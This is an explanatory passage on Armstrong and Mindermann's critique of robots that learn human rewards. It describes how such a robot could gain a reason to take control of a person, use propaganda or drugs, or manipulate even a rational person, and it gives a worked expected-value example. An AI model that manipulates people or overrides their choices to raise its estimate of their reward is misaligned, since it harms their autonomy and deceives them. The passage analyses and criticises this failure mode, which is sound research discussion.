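The game also does not solve the problem that Armstrong and Mindermann raised. To update its probabilities, the robot needs a model of how the human's actions depend on her reward, and the standard solution assumes that she plays perfectly. The student who misjudges her deadlines would mislead this robot too. A robot that asks questions can reduce the problem, but it still has to decide how much weight to give the answers.

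Armstrong and Mindermann raise a more troubling objection to any robot that maximises an irrational person's reward. If the person sometimes carries the coffee over the rug by mistake, a robot can raise their average reward by forcing them to go round the rug, so it has a reason to take control. The gain is small and the interference is mild here, but the same reasoning would give a robot a reason to use propaganda or drugs if it could.

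A robot may manipulate even a perfectly rational person. Suppose the person gets a reward of 6.2 when left alone, but the robot could manipulate them into wanting something very easy to provide. Providing it would give a reward of 100 by the manipulated person's new values and 6 by their original ones. If the robot assigns a 1% probability to the new wish being what the person really wants in that situation, the expected reward from manipulation is 0.01 × 100 + 0.99 × 6 = 6.94. This is more than 6.2, so the robot will manipulate them. Armstrong and Mindermann say a crude version of this already happens when a system shows people manipulative advertisements and infers from their purchases that they like the products.

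Armstrong and Mindermann tried to define such interference as putting a person in a situation where their behaviour serves their reward badly. That definition also counts a robot as interfering if it leaves an irrational person alone, because it could have made the person more rational. Armstrong and Mindermann acknowledge that their framework has no place for self-determination.
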